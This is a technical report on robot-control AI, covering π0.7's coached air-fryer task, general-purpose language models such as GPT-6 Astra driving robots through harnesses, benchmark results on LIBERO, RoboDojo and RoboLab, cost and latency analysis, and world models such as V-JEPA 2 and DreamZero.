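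### The air fryer, with and without coaching

Physical Intelligence also tried π0.7 on kitchen appliances for which it had collected no demonstrations. In the best-known attempt, a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made several false starts and completed only part of the task, according to the company's announcement post, *π0.7* (2026).

A person then told the robot, one step at a time, to grasp the handle with its left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with its right hand, put it in and close the air fryer. The robot did much better with this coaching. π0.5 and π0.6 performed very poorly with the same kind of coaching.

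The company then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the next instruction based on the scene, in place of the coach. On five tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker, the second model did roughly as well as a human coach, and nobody had to steer the robot to record new movements.

During coaching, the person supplied the order of the steps, and π0.7 supplied the movements for each one. The result therefore supports the claim that the model can apply familiar movements to an unfamiliar appliance, but it is not evidence that the model can work out how to use one. After the second model trained on successful coaching sessions, the task was no longer new to the system as a whole.

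### New combinations or remembered ones

Ai and colleagues present results like this as compositional generalisation, the ability to combine learned skills in ways that don't appear in the training data. Language models do something similar when they translate a sentence and return the translation in a data format that appeared in their training data only for other purposes.

Physical Intelligence searched the training data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company calls these "quite different" from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this, citing the DROID clip, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The task would be nearly the same with a sweet potato instead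 of the bottle.

Ai and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their dataset is so large that it is hard to establish which tasks are new, and that the model may succeed by "remixing" behaviour from other situations. They reply that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation. Whether the model is remixing also matters little to a user in practice, because either way the robot does the task without new demonstrations.

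The reply is reasonable as a point about usefulness, but it leaves open how far the ability extends, which matters to anyone predicting what the robot will do with an appliance that appears nowhere in the data. If π0.7 needs at least one clip of a similar machine, it is limited roughly to the kinds of appliances in its recordings. It can handle many more if it can put the task together from what it learned with drawers, handles and vegetables.

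The failed first attempt is slight evidence against simple recall, since a model that had memorised the clip might have finished the job without coaching. Retraining π0.7 without any air fryer data would be a better test. In a coarser test, Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the company's robot data, and the model did much worse on new short tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Variety clearly helps, but the experiment can't show whether it does so by giving the model parts to combine or by making the data more likely to include a close match to the new task.

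*Same Scene, Different Task* (October 2026) studies the question under tighter control. The training demonstrations include every skill needed for a test task, but never in that combination. A model can then fail by carrying out a combination it saw in a similar scene, regardless of the instruction. To counter this, the study proposes extra training on unseen combinations and tests it on models from the π and GR00T families in simulation and on π0.5 with a real robot.

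These models also remain less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, compared with more than 90% for many familiar tasks.

### Models since π0.7

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets other developers adapt its latest models to their own robots and run them over the internet. At the end of that month, the company listed no newer model among its research posts.

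Other researchers have questioned how VLAs process images. Most use a vision encoder, a network trained beforehand to summarise pictures, and the rest of the model receives only the summary. The summary may be enough to tell a cup from a bowl but can lose the exact edges and depths that a gripper needs. NEO-VLA, the model in Fan and colleagues' November study, has no separate encoder. It passes small squares of the image directly into a 2-billion-parameter backbone with 40 layers, and its action expert can take information from any layer.

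When the backbone was frozen, action experts that included its early layers did better than equally large ones that used only the later layers. After full training, a mixture of early and late layers worked best. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, NEO-VLA also did better than versions built on either of two conventional backbones, with the same action expert design and robot data. Fan and colleagues caution that the backbones differ in capacity and earlier training, so the missing encoder may not explain the whole gain. Their results still suggest that some of the spatial detail a robot needs is in layers of the pretrained model that many VLAs don't use.

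## General-purpose language models that control robots directly

A VLA learns movement from recordings of robots. A general-purpose language model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot, without extra training on robot data, if software called a harness connects the two. The harness gives the model camera images, a set of commands and a limit on how often it can use them. The model then either writes a program that moves the robot or chooses each movement itself. In July 2026, the best general-purpose models still failed almost every time they had to choose a robot arm's movements. Two months later, Astra outscored every specialised model on a major simulated benchmark, although it was far slower and damaged equipment when researchers tried it on real robots.

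### Writing programs for robots

In 2022, Google researchers introduced Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a short program for each instruction. The model combines functions supplied by developers, such as ones that locate an object or move the gripper to a point. To put a cup 10 centimetres to the left of a plate, the program would look up the plate's position, subtract 0.1 metres from its sideways coordinate and place the cup there. Unlike SayCan, which could only pick from a list of skills, Code as Policies can do arithmetic, repeat a step for every object on the table and check whether a condition holds. Its ability to grasp objects is still limited by the grasping function it calls.

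Later systems of this kind rewrite the program several times during a task, which *RHO* describes as often too slow for real-time control. In RHO, a coding agent, which is a language model that can run and revise its own programs, writes and revises the program before the robot starts. The agent writes a set of files, tests them and uses the results to improve them. The project's page, *Robotics Harness Optimization*, reports that the finished program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials on tasks kept back for testing, compared with 210 for a program that the agent wrote in one attempt. The finished program ran without calling a language model to write more code, while an earlier system made up to 66 such calls per trial.

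Anthropic has tested Claude's ability to program a robot in two studies called Project Fetch. In the first study, in 2025, it randomly assigned teams of its employees to work with or without Claude on getting a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The teams had to drive the dog with the manufacturer's controller, connect to its camera and lidar, write their own program to steer it, track its path, and detect the ball. Finally, they had to combine all this so that the dog retrieved the ball by itself.

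In the second study, conducted in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone in three trials on the parts that didn't require a person to hold a controller. It was about 20 times as fast as the previous year's best team, which had used Opus 4.1, according to Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), but the robot dog still failed to fetch the ball. The study therefore found a large improvement in writing robot software but a much smaller one in physical performance. In a passage quoted by Import AI's *the bitter lesson for robotics ais complete week long programming tasks* (2026), Anthropic attributes the progress to "much more general scaling" rather than a concerted effort on robotics.

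### Choosing one movement at a time

A model can also choose the gripper's next position directly, without a program. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lets a model control two simulated arms this way. At the start, the model receives the instruction, a description of the task with its scoring rules, and facts about the robot, such as the height of the table and the reach of each arm.

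At each turn, the model receives three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, and 14 numbers that give the position and orientation of each gripper and how far open it is. The model must answer with either a command to move one or both grippers to new positions or a command to give up. Conventional software rejects targets that are out of reach, calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper at the target, plans a path and moves the arm. At the next turn, the model receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target, for example 20 millimetres.

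The model gets no distance measurements, so it must estimate positions in metres from ordinary images. If new images after a movement show that the gripper stopped short of a cup, the model can give a corrected position, but it can't adjust a movement in progress. The harness allows 100 turns and keeps all the text, but only the images from the last two turns.

Zhang and colleagues cite an early example of this approach, a 2024 study in which GPT-4 generated detailed paths for a gripper. Other models had to find the objects for GPT-4, and the test covered only 30 tasks.

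### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, compared several ways of connecting language models to robots. They tested Claude models from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, along with models from other companies. The best results varied widely with the method of control:

| What the model controlled | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Joints of a simulated humanoid, directly or through code | Stand up from the ground | No model succeeded |
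| A simulated robot dog, through code | Keep its balance | Nearly two seconds |
| Gripper movements of a simulated arm | LIBERO kitchen tasks | 5.5% success |
| The same arm, with a cursor for measuring distance | Ten of these tasks | 32% success for Mythos Preview, up from 6% |
| Walking directions for a robot dog with a trained gait | Eleven navigation tasks | 54 points out of 100 |

Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.5% on the LIBERO benchmark. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 86%, according to Understanding Robots. The newer general-purpose models often reached and touched the right object but then failed to grasp or place it.

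Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models worked, so slowness did not cause these failures. Balancing a legged robot in real time would have required about 83 commands a second, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one, making them 200 to 400 times too slow.

The cursor is a small red cross on the gripper camera's image. The model can move the cross and query what object is under it and how far away that object is. These single distance readings helped the models, but when Berman and colleagues also tried a full depth map, an image in which colour indicates distance, it made little difference. The models apparently couldn't extract the distance they needed from the thousands in the image. A compass reading helped every model steer the robot dog, while most other visual aids did little.

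Berman and colleagues also had the language models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. On the standard LIBERO tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overrode good proposals too often and did worse than two older Claude models. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, some of the newer models improved the results slightly, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

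The models' spatial errors could be serious on a real robot dog. While looking for a table marked with a blue X, Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging towards the glass. The researchers stopped the dog before it hit the door. No model guided the dog through a full lap of the office corridors, usually because it lost track of where the dog was or whether it had already turned.

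### RoboDojo and the specialised models

A good VLA can complete four in five LIBERO tasks without much difficulty if it has trained on very similar ones. Researchers from Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking and other universities released a much harder benchmark, RoboDojo, in July 2026. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms and 18 real tasks, six on each of three robots.

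The simulated tasks test five abilities. Twelve test generalisation to new lighting, backgrounds and objects, with up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. Six require memory, such as watching another arm put objects in a basket and then repeating the order. Eight have many steps, and eight require precision, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes. The last eight are "open" tasks, which require the model to combine familiar skills to follow instructions that don't appear in the training data. Developers can train their models on 20.7 hours of simulated demonstrations, which include no open tasks. Each model then attempts every task 50 times, and its overall score is the average of its scores for the five abilities.

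Each model gets ten attempts at each real task, and three evaluators score the recordings without knowing which model produced them. To put every object back in the same place, the organisers overlay an image of the planned layout on the live camera view. The simulated and real results aren't directly comparable because the two sets of tasks don't match.

Chen and colleagues began with 30 specialised policies. By 10 September 2026, the public list for the simulated tasks had 40. The best, DM0.5, succeeded 19.3% of the time, and the tenth-best about 7%. These policies had trained on demonstrations of most of the tasks, so unfamiliar tasks can't fully explain the low scores.

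### GPT-6 Astra

Zhang and colleagues then tested Astra on all 42 simulated tasks with the harness described above. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials, averaged over the five abilities, and ranked ahead of all 40 specialised policies. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's success.

| Success rate | Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) |
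|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Open tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra leads only because of the open tasks. Without them, it would average 20.4% and DM0.5 would average 23.7%. Astra's result is more impressive given that it had no demonstrations, while the specialised policies had them for the other tasks. But unlike the specialised policies, Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring rules.

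The differences are even larger on individual tasks. When the task was to solve equations by arranging objects, Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts and the specialised policies in none. But Astra built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the task, while one specialised policy completed it in 90% of attempts.

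Zhang and colleagues tested how Astra corrects its mistakes by interfering with eight pick-up scenes it had already solved. Astra succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in six with the images mirrored, in four with the coordinate axes reversed, and in three when the software shifted every movement by about 10 centimetres in a random direction. In one successful run with reversed axes, Astra wrote that it had confused forward and back, then adjusted its commands. A policy that only replayed learned movements would be unlikely to recover like this, but eight scenes with one attempt each are too few to establish how often Astra does.

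Zhang and colleagues also planned to run RoboDojo's real tasks but stopped early because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of these commands damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

Astra did much better on simpler physical tasks. Robocurve, described in Y Combinator's *Robocurve* as a company that builds independent benchmarks for robots in the real world, asked models to put a block in a bowl. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts and Astra in 95% (19 of 20). But Astra fitted a tight puzzle piece into place in only 2 of 20 attempts. The results follow the same pattern as RoboDojo's. A puzzle piece has to be close to the right position and at the right angle, while a block can land almost anywhere in a bowl.

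### How much depends on the harness

Robocurve later had Astra stand three bottles upright using two different sets of controls. The original controls required a new model response before almost every movement. The modified controls, which Robocurve developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, let Astra change the arm's speed and send several commands at once. With the same limit on model calls, successful attempts rose from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10, according to Laurente-Ticong. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. The performance of GPT-6.2 Astra, the version released in November, also depends on its harness. It scored 66% with one and 97% with another.

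Toloka, a data company, compared different roles for Astra on a real two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes two tests of 20 scenes each, an easier one with one object and one container and a harder one with three objects and two containers. When Astra wrote a conventional program to find the object, build a three-dimensional scene and plan the path, the robot succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made motions, based on text descriptions, the robot succeeded in 25% of the easier scenes. When Astra used the images and directed the movement itself, the robot succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes.

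The program was good at identifying the right object but failed on odd shapes such as clamps, because someone has to write code for every such case in advance. Astra could adjust its approach when it received a new image. However, Toloka tested only one program on one robot, and RHO's results suggest that an agent could improve such a program a lot by testing and revising it.

There is further evidence from RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks on which two teams tested the original Astra:

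| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Astra, standard number of steps (joint research team) | 57.1% |
| Astra, one decision at a time (NVIDIA) | 66.3% |
| Astra, ten times as many steps (joint research team) | 69.2% |
| Astra, working in a continuous Codex session (NVIDIA) | 74.8% |
| Best specialised model on the public list | 51.0% |

Astra beat the best specialised model in all four set-ups, by 6 to 24 percentage points. NVIDIA didn't itself run the specialised model that scored 51%. The two specialised models it ran, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5, scored 36.8% and 28.0%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the joint research team's figures, and the others appear in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

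Whether demonstrations help depends on how the model receives them. The joint research team found that Astra's success rate on RoboDojo nearly doubled after it studied demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues instead gave Astra a single demonstration from a different layout of the same task, and its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration was shown as images and to 12.9% when it was described in text. Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

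A success rate therefore measures a model and a harness together. Crediting the model with an improvement is reasonable when the harness stays the same, as with GPT-5.5 and Astra on RoboDojo. Comparisons across studies are much less reliable. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) adds that the early reports on Astra each focus on particular benchmarks or settings, so they describe its abilities only partially.

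### A humanoid that can't grip

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model had five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for itself before the scored attempts, which took place in altered rooms.

All nine models worked under the same conditions, so comparing their results is useful. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 points out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5, and the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 29.1. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

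GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect results on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. The piano and abacus tasks require the robot to press or slide something without holding it. The laundry and dish tasks required a grip, which the models almost never managed. The robot's hands may also have hidden the objects from its head camera, a problem that the wrist cameras on RoboDojo's arms reduce. The rapid rise in scores is therefore weak evidence about whether general-purpose models are learning to use fingers.

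*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robotics company Galbot, found a similar weakness. When turning an object within a robot hand, Astra struggled to coordinate the contacts between the fingers and the object. It did better when combined with a specialised policy, succeeding in five of ten trials with a dexterous hand.

### Time and cost

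In NVIDIA's RoboLab tests, Astra took an average of 18.6 seconds per decision, while the specialised models took milliseconds. A trial with 100 decisions would therefore take Astra 31 minutes.

In August 2026, the robotics start-up Generalist demonstrated a model that removed a piece of paper from a bowl and put a block inside. A day later, Robocurve got Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to do the same task, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for Generalist's specialised model.

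Costs vary even more than times. Toloka paid about $5 per attempt. In NVIDIA's tests, each success cost $1.96 when Astra made one decision at a time and $36.40 when it worked in a continuous Codex session. The second method cost almost 19 times as much for a gain of 8.5 percentage points.

Much of the expense comes from sending the same history to the model again and again. If each turn adds k tokens and the harness resends everything at every turn, the total after n turns is

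k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2.

With 1,000 tokens per turn and 100 turns, the model receives about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. Providers charge less for cached input, which the model has already processed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.40 for cached input. At those prices, the input would cost about $40 without caching and less than $3 with it, not counting the model's answers. A harness that drops old images, asks for fewer decisions or makes good use of the cache can therefore cut costs sharply without changing the model.

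GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices are 20% lower than its predecessor's. By contrast, a model of a few billion parameters, such as π0.5, can run on a single local processor with no fee per decision, but someone usually has to collect demonstrations and train it for the robot and the task.

The specialised model becomes cheaper overall once its savings per task add up to more than the cost of this preparation. If the preparation cost $20,000 and the general-purpose model cost $5 more per task, the two would break even after 4,000 tasks. A busy warehouse arm might do that many in a few days, but a household robot might never do that many. If the difference were $0.50 per task, breaking even would take 40,000 tasks.

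### Will general-purpose models replace specialised ones?

OpenAI has acted as if general-purpose models might be able to control robots directly. In November 2026 it dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. It told reporters that its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on video models such as Sora, then found that they could apply general-purpose models like Astra to robots directly. The reorganisation is weak evidence about the technology, however, because OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs and is still developing a humanoid that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wants to show publicly in 2027.

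The better argument for replacement is how quickly general-purpose models are improving. They went from 5.5% on LIBERO in July to first place on RoboDojo in September, and Anthropic's account of Project Fetch suggests that at least some such progress comes without work specific to robots. Robotics could then benefit from the far larger sums that companies spend on models for office work and programming. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra was "not very useful" for robots at present but that its abilities had "kind of shocked people".

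Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, argues that specialised models are also becoming more general. He used to worry that all their ability to handle new situations came from the language model and that robot data added little. He now believes that physical data also teaches models to generalise. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, points out that robotics companies have experience from machines in real factories, which AI laboratories may lack. If precision depends on data from such machines, Astra's 4% result on RoboDojo's precision tasks may improve more slowly than its results on open tasks.

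Latency is a more immediate obstacle, at least for machines that can't stand still. A model can save time by sending several commands at once, as Robocurve's bottle test showed, but as with any long action chunk, the robot is then slower to respond to changes around it. This is harmless when it is handling a bottle on a table but dangerous when a person is nearby. Faster processors will reduce the latency, but a legged robot would need a speed-up of at least 200 times. Berman and colleagues consider a fixed laboratory arm a plausible early use because it can wait for the model.

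Controlling force is a related problem. RoboDojo's harness lets the model specify where the gripper should go but not how hard it should press, and a camera image may not reveal that a plug has jammed until the arm has bent a pin. Force sensors can measure the contact, but Berman and colleagues gave their models these readings only after each movement, when it was too late to prevent damage. A fast local controller could limit the force while the language model decides what to do next, but the robot would then depend on a second system again. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results don't distinguish the effects of missing physical knowledge from those of limited cameras and commands, so some of Astra's clumsiness may be due to its harness.

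Another objection is that Astra is too large to run on a robot. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil needs an onboard system that can put the pan down if the connection fails. According to unwire.hk, Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, interprets OpenAI's reorganisation as a sign that the company no longer treats robotics as a special problem. But he still expects robots to need small, specialised models that work offline.

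Those small models could still learn much of their skill from large ones. Understanding Robots predicts that developers will use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, and Berman and colleagues suggest that even rare successes by a language model could provide examples for training robots. Waymo already trains the small models in its cars to reproduce the behaviour of much larger ones. Similarly, a robotics company could train a small model to copy a slow general-purpose model that has worked out how to handle an unfamiliar object, if the large model succeeds often enough and its movements are worth copying. For tasks such as building towers and inserting tubes, specialised models would at present provide better examples to copy.

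## Predicting what an action will do: world models

A VLA learns which movement to make next, but its training doesn't require it to predict what that movement will do. A world model makes this prediction. Given the present state s and an action a, it estimates the next state:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ).

The state in a world model can be a few measurements, such as the positions of a gripper and a cup, or a camera image, or a list of numbers that a network computes from the image. Engineers have long written such models by hand for a robot's own joints. Newer models learn from video, which also shows cups, cloth and people. A robot can use a world model to compare possible movements before it makes one, and developers can use it to train and test policies without a robot.

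### Trying out actions before moving

A planner with a world model proposes several sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, and scores each result by its distance from the goal. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence. The planner then takes in a new camera image and repeats the process.

Suppose a gripper at 0 centimetres has to push a cup from 6 centimetres to 12, and can move up to 5 centimetres at a time. In a simple world model, the gripper moves exactly as far as commanded and pushes the cup ahead of it once they touch.

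| Proposed movements (cm) | Predicted gripper position | Predicted cup position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The planner picks the second sequence. Suppose the model is wrong, and the arm moves only 80% as far as commanded. Running the whole sequence without checking would leave the cup at 9.6 centimetres. A planner that checks the scene after every movement would instead command movements of 5, 5, 4 and 0.8 centimetres, and the cup would end up at 11.84. Replanning can't fix every error, though. If the arm moved further than commanded, the cup could slide past the mark, and this gripper can't pull it back.

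Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same cycle to camera images. Its network first trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicts a numerical summary of each hidden part, not the pixels. Predicting pixels would require details such as the position of every leaf on a tree, which are mostly unpredictable and rarely matter to a robot.

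Internet videos don't include robot commands, so this network couldn't yet predict the effect of an action. Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from DROID. The second network learned how the summary changes when the gripper moves, turns, opens or closes. The recordings included failures, and nobody had to label the tasks or their outcomes.

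To set a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner scores a sequence of T actions as

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted summary ẑ_T and the summary of the photograph. It draws random sequences from bell curves, keeps those with the lowest scores, fits new curves to them, and repeats this several times.

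Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, using one ordinary camera. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 centimetres of its target. This shows that the model had learned roughly what its commands do, but 4 centimetres is a large error for grasping a cup by its handle. The system could also pick up objects and place them elsewhere, but a person had to do part of the planning by supplying two extra photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination.

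The team ran the same tests with Octo, a VLA, and with a version of Cosmos, a family of NVIDIA models that generate video. The Cosmos model had been trained on 20 million hours of video, and Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report using a Cosmos model to control a robot. All three systems were good at reaching for a target and differed clearly only when handling objects.

### Predicting the video and the movement together

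Searching through possible actions takes a lot of computation. If a planner tries 500 sequences of two movements and refines them over five rounds, it needs 5,000 predictions before the robot moves. This is impractical when every prediction is a detailed video. A world action model avoids the search by generating a video of the future together with the movements that would produce it.

NVIDIA's DreamZero works this way. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe the task as a product of two terms. Leaving out the robot's joint positions, it is

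p(video, movements | past images, instruction) = p(video | past images, instruction) × p(movements | past images, video).

The first term describes what the cameras would record if the robot followed the instruction, and the second describes which movements would lead from the present image to those future ones. A model can learn much of what it needs for the first term from internet video, but the second requires robot recordings that include the commands.

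A single network with 14 billion parameters handles both terms. It starts from random noise and refines the video and the movements together, much as π0 refines movements alone. Each clip covers 1.6 seconds, or 48 movement steps on the two-armed AgiBot G1. After the robot moves, the software replaces the predicted images with real ones, so mistakes in one clip don't carry over into the next.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied work by remotely controlled AgiBots in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They trained a separate version for a single Franka arm on DROID. For comparison, they trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on the same data. Both had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. All the AgiBot tests used unfamiliar places and objects.

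| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data: average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks: average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks: average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks: completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. Average progress gives credit for partly finished tasks, and the VLAs often earned some by reaching for an object regardless of the instruction. On the stricter measure of completed tasks, DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts with the Franka arm and the best VLA finished 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AgiBot results are stronger evidence, with 80 attempts in each row and more than twice the progress, although NVIDIA was testing its own model.

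The advantage was also smaller on tasks for which every model received extra training. DreamZero packed fruit much better than the VLAs but folded shirts and cleared tables only about as well as they did.

Ye and colleagues checked whether network size explained the results. On simple pick-and-place tasks, a smaller DreamZero with 5 billion parameters made 21% progress, while the full version made 50%. VLAs of both sizes, without earlier robot training, made no progress. Training the full DreamZero on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations instead of varied ones reduced its progress to 33%.

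Because the model is trained partly to predict video, it can also learn from recordings without commands, such as video of people, which is far more plentiful than robot data. Twelve minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks raised DreamZero's progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%. The size of this gain is very uncertain, since the standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points.

### Speed, and learning from a slower model

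DreamZero originally took 5.7 seconds to generate each clip on one processor, more than three times as long as the clip itself. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 150 milliseconds on two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors, or about seven updates a second. They reused calculations between refinement steps and stored numbers less precisely. They also trained the model to choose clean movements while its video was still noisy, so it needed only one refinement step instead of four. On a table-clearing task, average progress was 83% with four steps, 74% with one step and this training, and 52% with one step without it.

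Few robots have access to processors like these. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (Dao, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamZero takes 3 seconds per decision on an H100 and needs 45.9 gigabytes of memory. π0.5 takes 65 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Ye and colleagues list speed-ups that imply about 0.6 seconds per decision for DreamZero on H100s. This conflicts with the 3-second figure, but it is still about nine times as long as π0.5 takes on a cheaper card.

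Dao and colleagues tried to give a VLA what a world model has learned without the computation needed to run the world model. They used Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's 2026 model, which has separate parts for interpreting scenes and for generating video, actions and sound. They ran the interpreting part once over the training images and saved its internal numbers. They then trained a VLA with 0.8 billion parameters to produce similar numbers while it learned to move. The finished VLA runs without Cosmos and takes 32 milliseconds per decision.

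Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 95.3% to 97.9%. On a real arm that had to move two eggs from a crate to a basket, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with 14 without the extra training. These modest gains may not all come from predicting the future, since the part of Cosmos that Dao and colleagues used is based on a vision-language model. However, internal numbers from V-JEPA 2 also raised the LIBERO success rate by 1.2 percentage points, and those from a video-based world action model raised it by 1.6.

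### Comparisons with VLAs

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that world action models perform better than VLAs in unfamiliar situations. Later comparisons are mixed. In *OpenWAM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined a 5-billion-parameter video model with a 1-billion-parameter action network. They compared the resulting model with other models' published results on eight simulated benchmarks. It led the next-best model by about 4 points on EBench, which uses mobile two-armed robots, but the best VLAs were ahead on RoboDojo. VLAs also did better on a version of the RoboTwin benchmark in which models train in tidy scenes and are then tested in randomised ones. This result counts against the claim that predicting video helps most in unfamiliar scenes.

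LIBERO-Plus tests models trained on LIBERO after changes to the camera, lighting, wording and other conditions. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects these success rates from earlier papers:

| Model | Type | Overall | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 71.4% | 23.4% |
| LingBot-VA | World action model | 69.5% | 40.9% |
| π0 | VLA | 53.6% | 13.8% |

The gap between π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the same company, is larger than the gap between LingBot-VA and either of them. Training can therefore matter more than model type. On the standard version of LIBERO, the best VLA and the best world-model policy that Dao and colleagues list both score 99.2%, so this benchmark can no longer separate the two types.

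Success rates can also hide differences in behaviour. In simulation, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that world action models often made more progress with the right object and disturbed other objects less. The study compared finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that predicting the future caused these differences.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with their own model are more informative about causes because they changed one thing at a time. The part of the model that chose the movements needed access to the predicted video; predicting video and movement side by side wasn't enough. With 600 hours of additional training data, robot recordings alone gave the best results in familiar scenes, but replacing some of the recordings with first-person video of people gave better results in unfamiliar scenes. Their finished model takes about 170 milliseconds per action chunk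 on an RTX 5090, so a world action model doesn't have to use as much computing power as DreamZero. In the tests, though, the robot stood still while the model computed each chunk.

### Practising and testing in generated video

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists producing training data and evaluating policies as uses for predicted futures besides planning. In both, the policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to choose the next movement. Because no robot moves, nobody has to put the objects back after each attempt.

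Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used this method to improve π0.5 on five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. They ran the policy 50 times per task on a real arm and recorded which attempts succeeded. They used these recordings to train the world model further, then generated 500 attempts per task inside it. A vision-language model judged which generated attempts had worked. They then trained the policy on the real and generated successes, and ran the whole process twice.

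The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to the generated attempts, so most of the improvement came from real practice. The generated attempts took little robot time, but the world model first had to learn from real attempts at the same tasks.

Those real attempts mattered because many world models are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, so they often predict success when a real grasp would fail. Guo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 real clips of the robot handling an object, 30 of which had ended in success and 20 in failure.

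| Further training of the world model | Successes predicted correctly | Failures predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

Eleven of the first model's 39 predicted successes were actually failures, so more than a quarter of the examples selected for training would have contained movements that don't work. Only 1 of the second model's 27 predicted successes was a failure.

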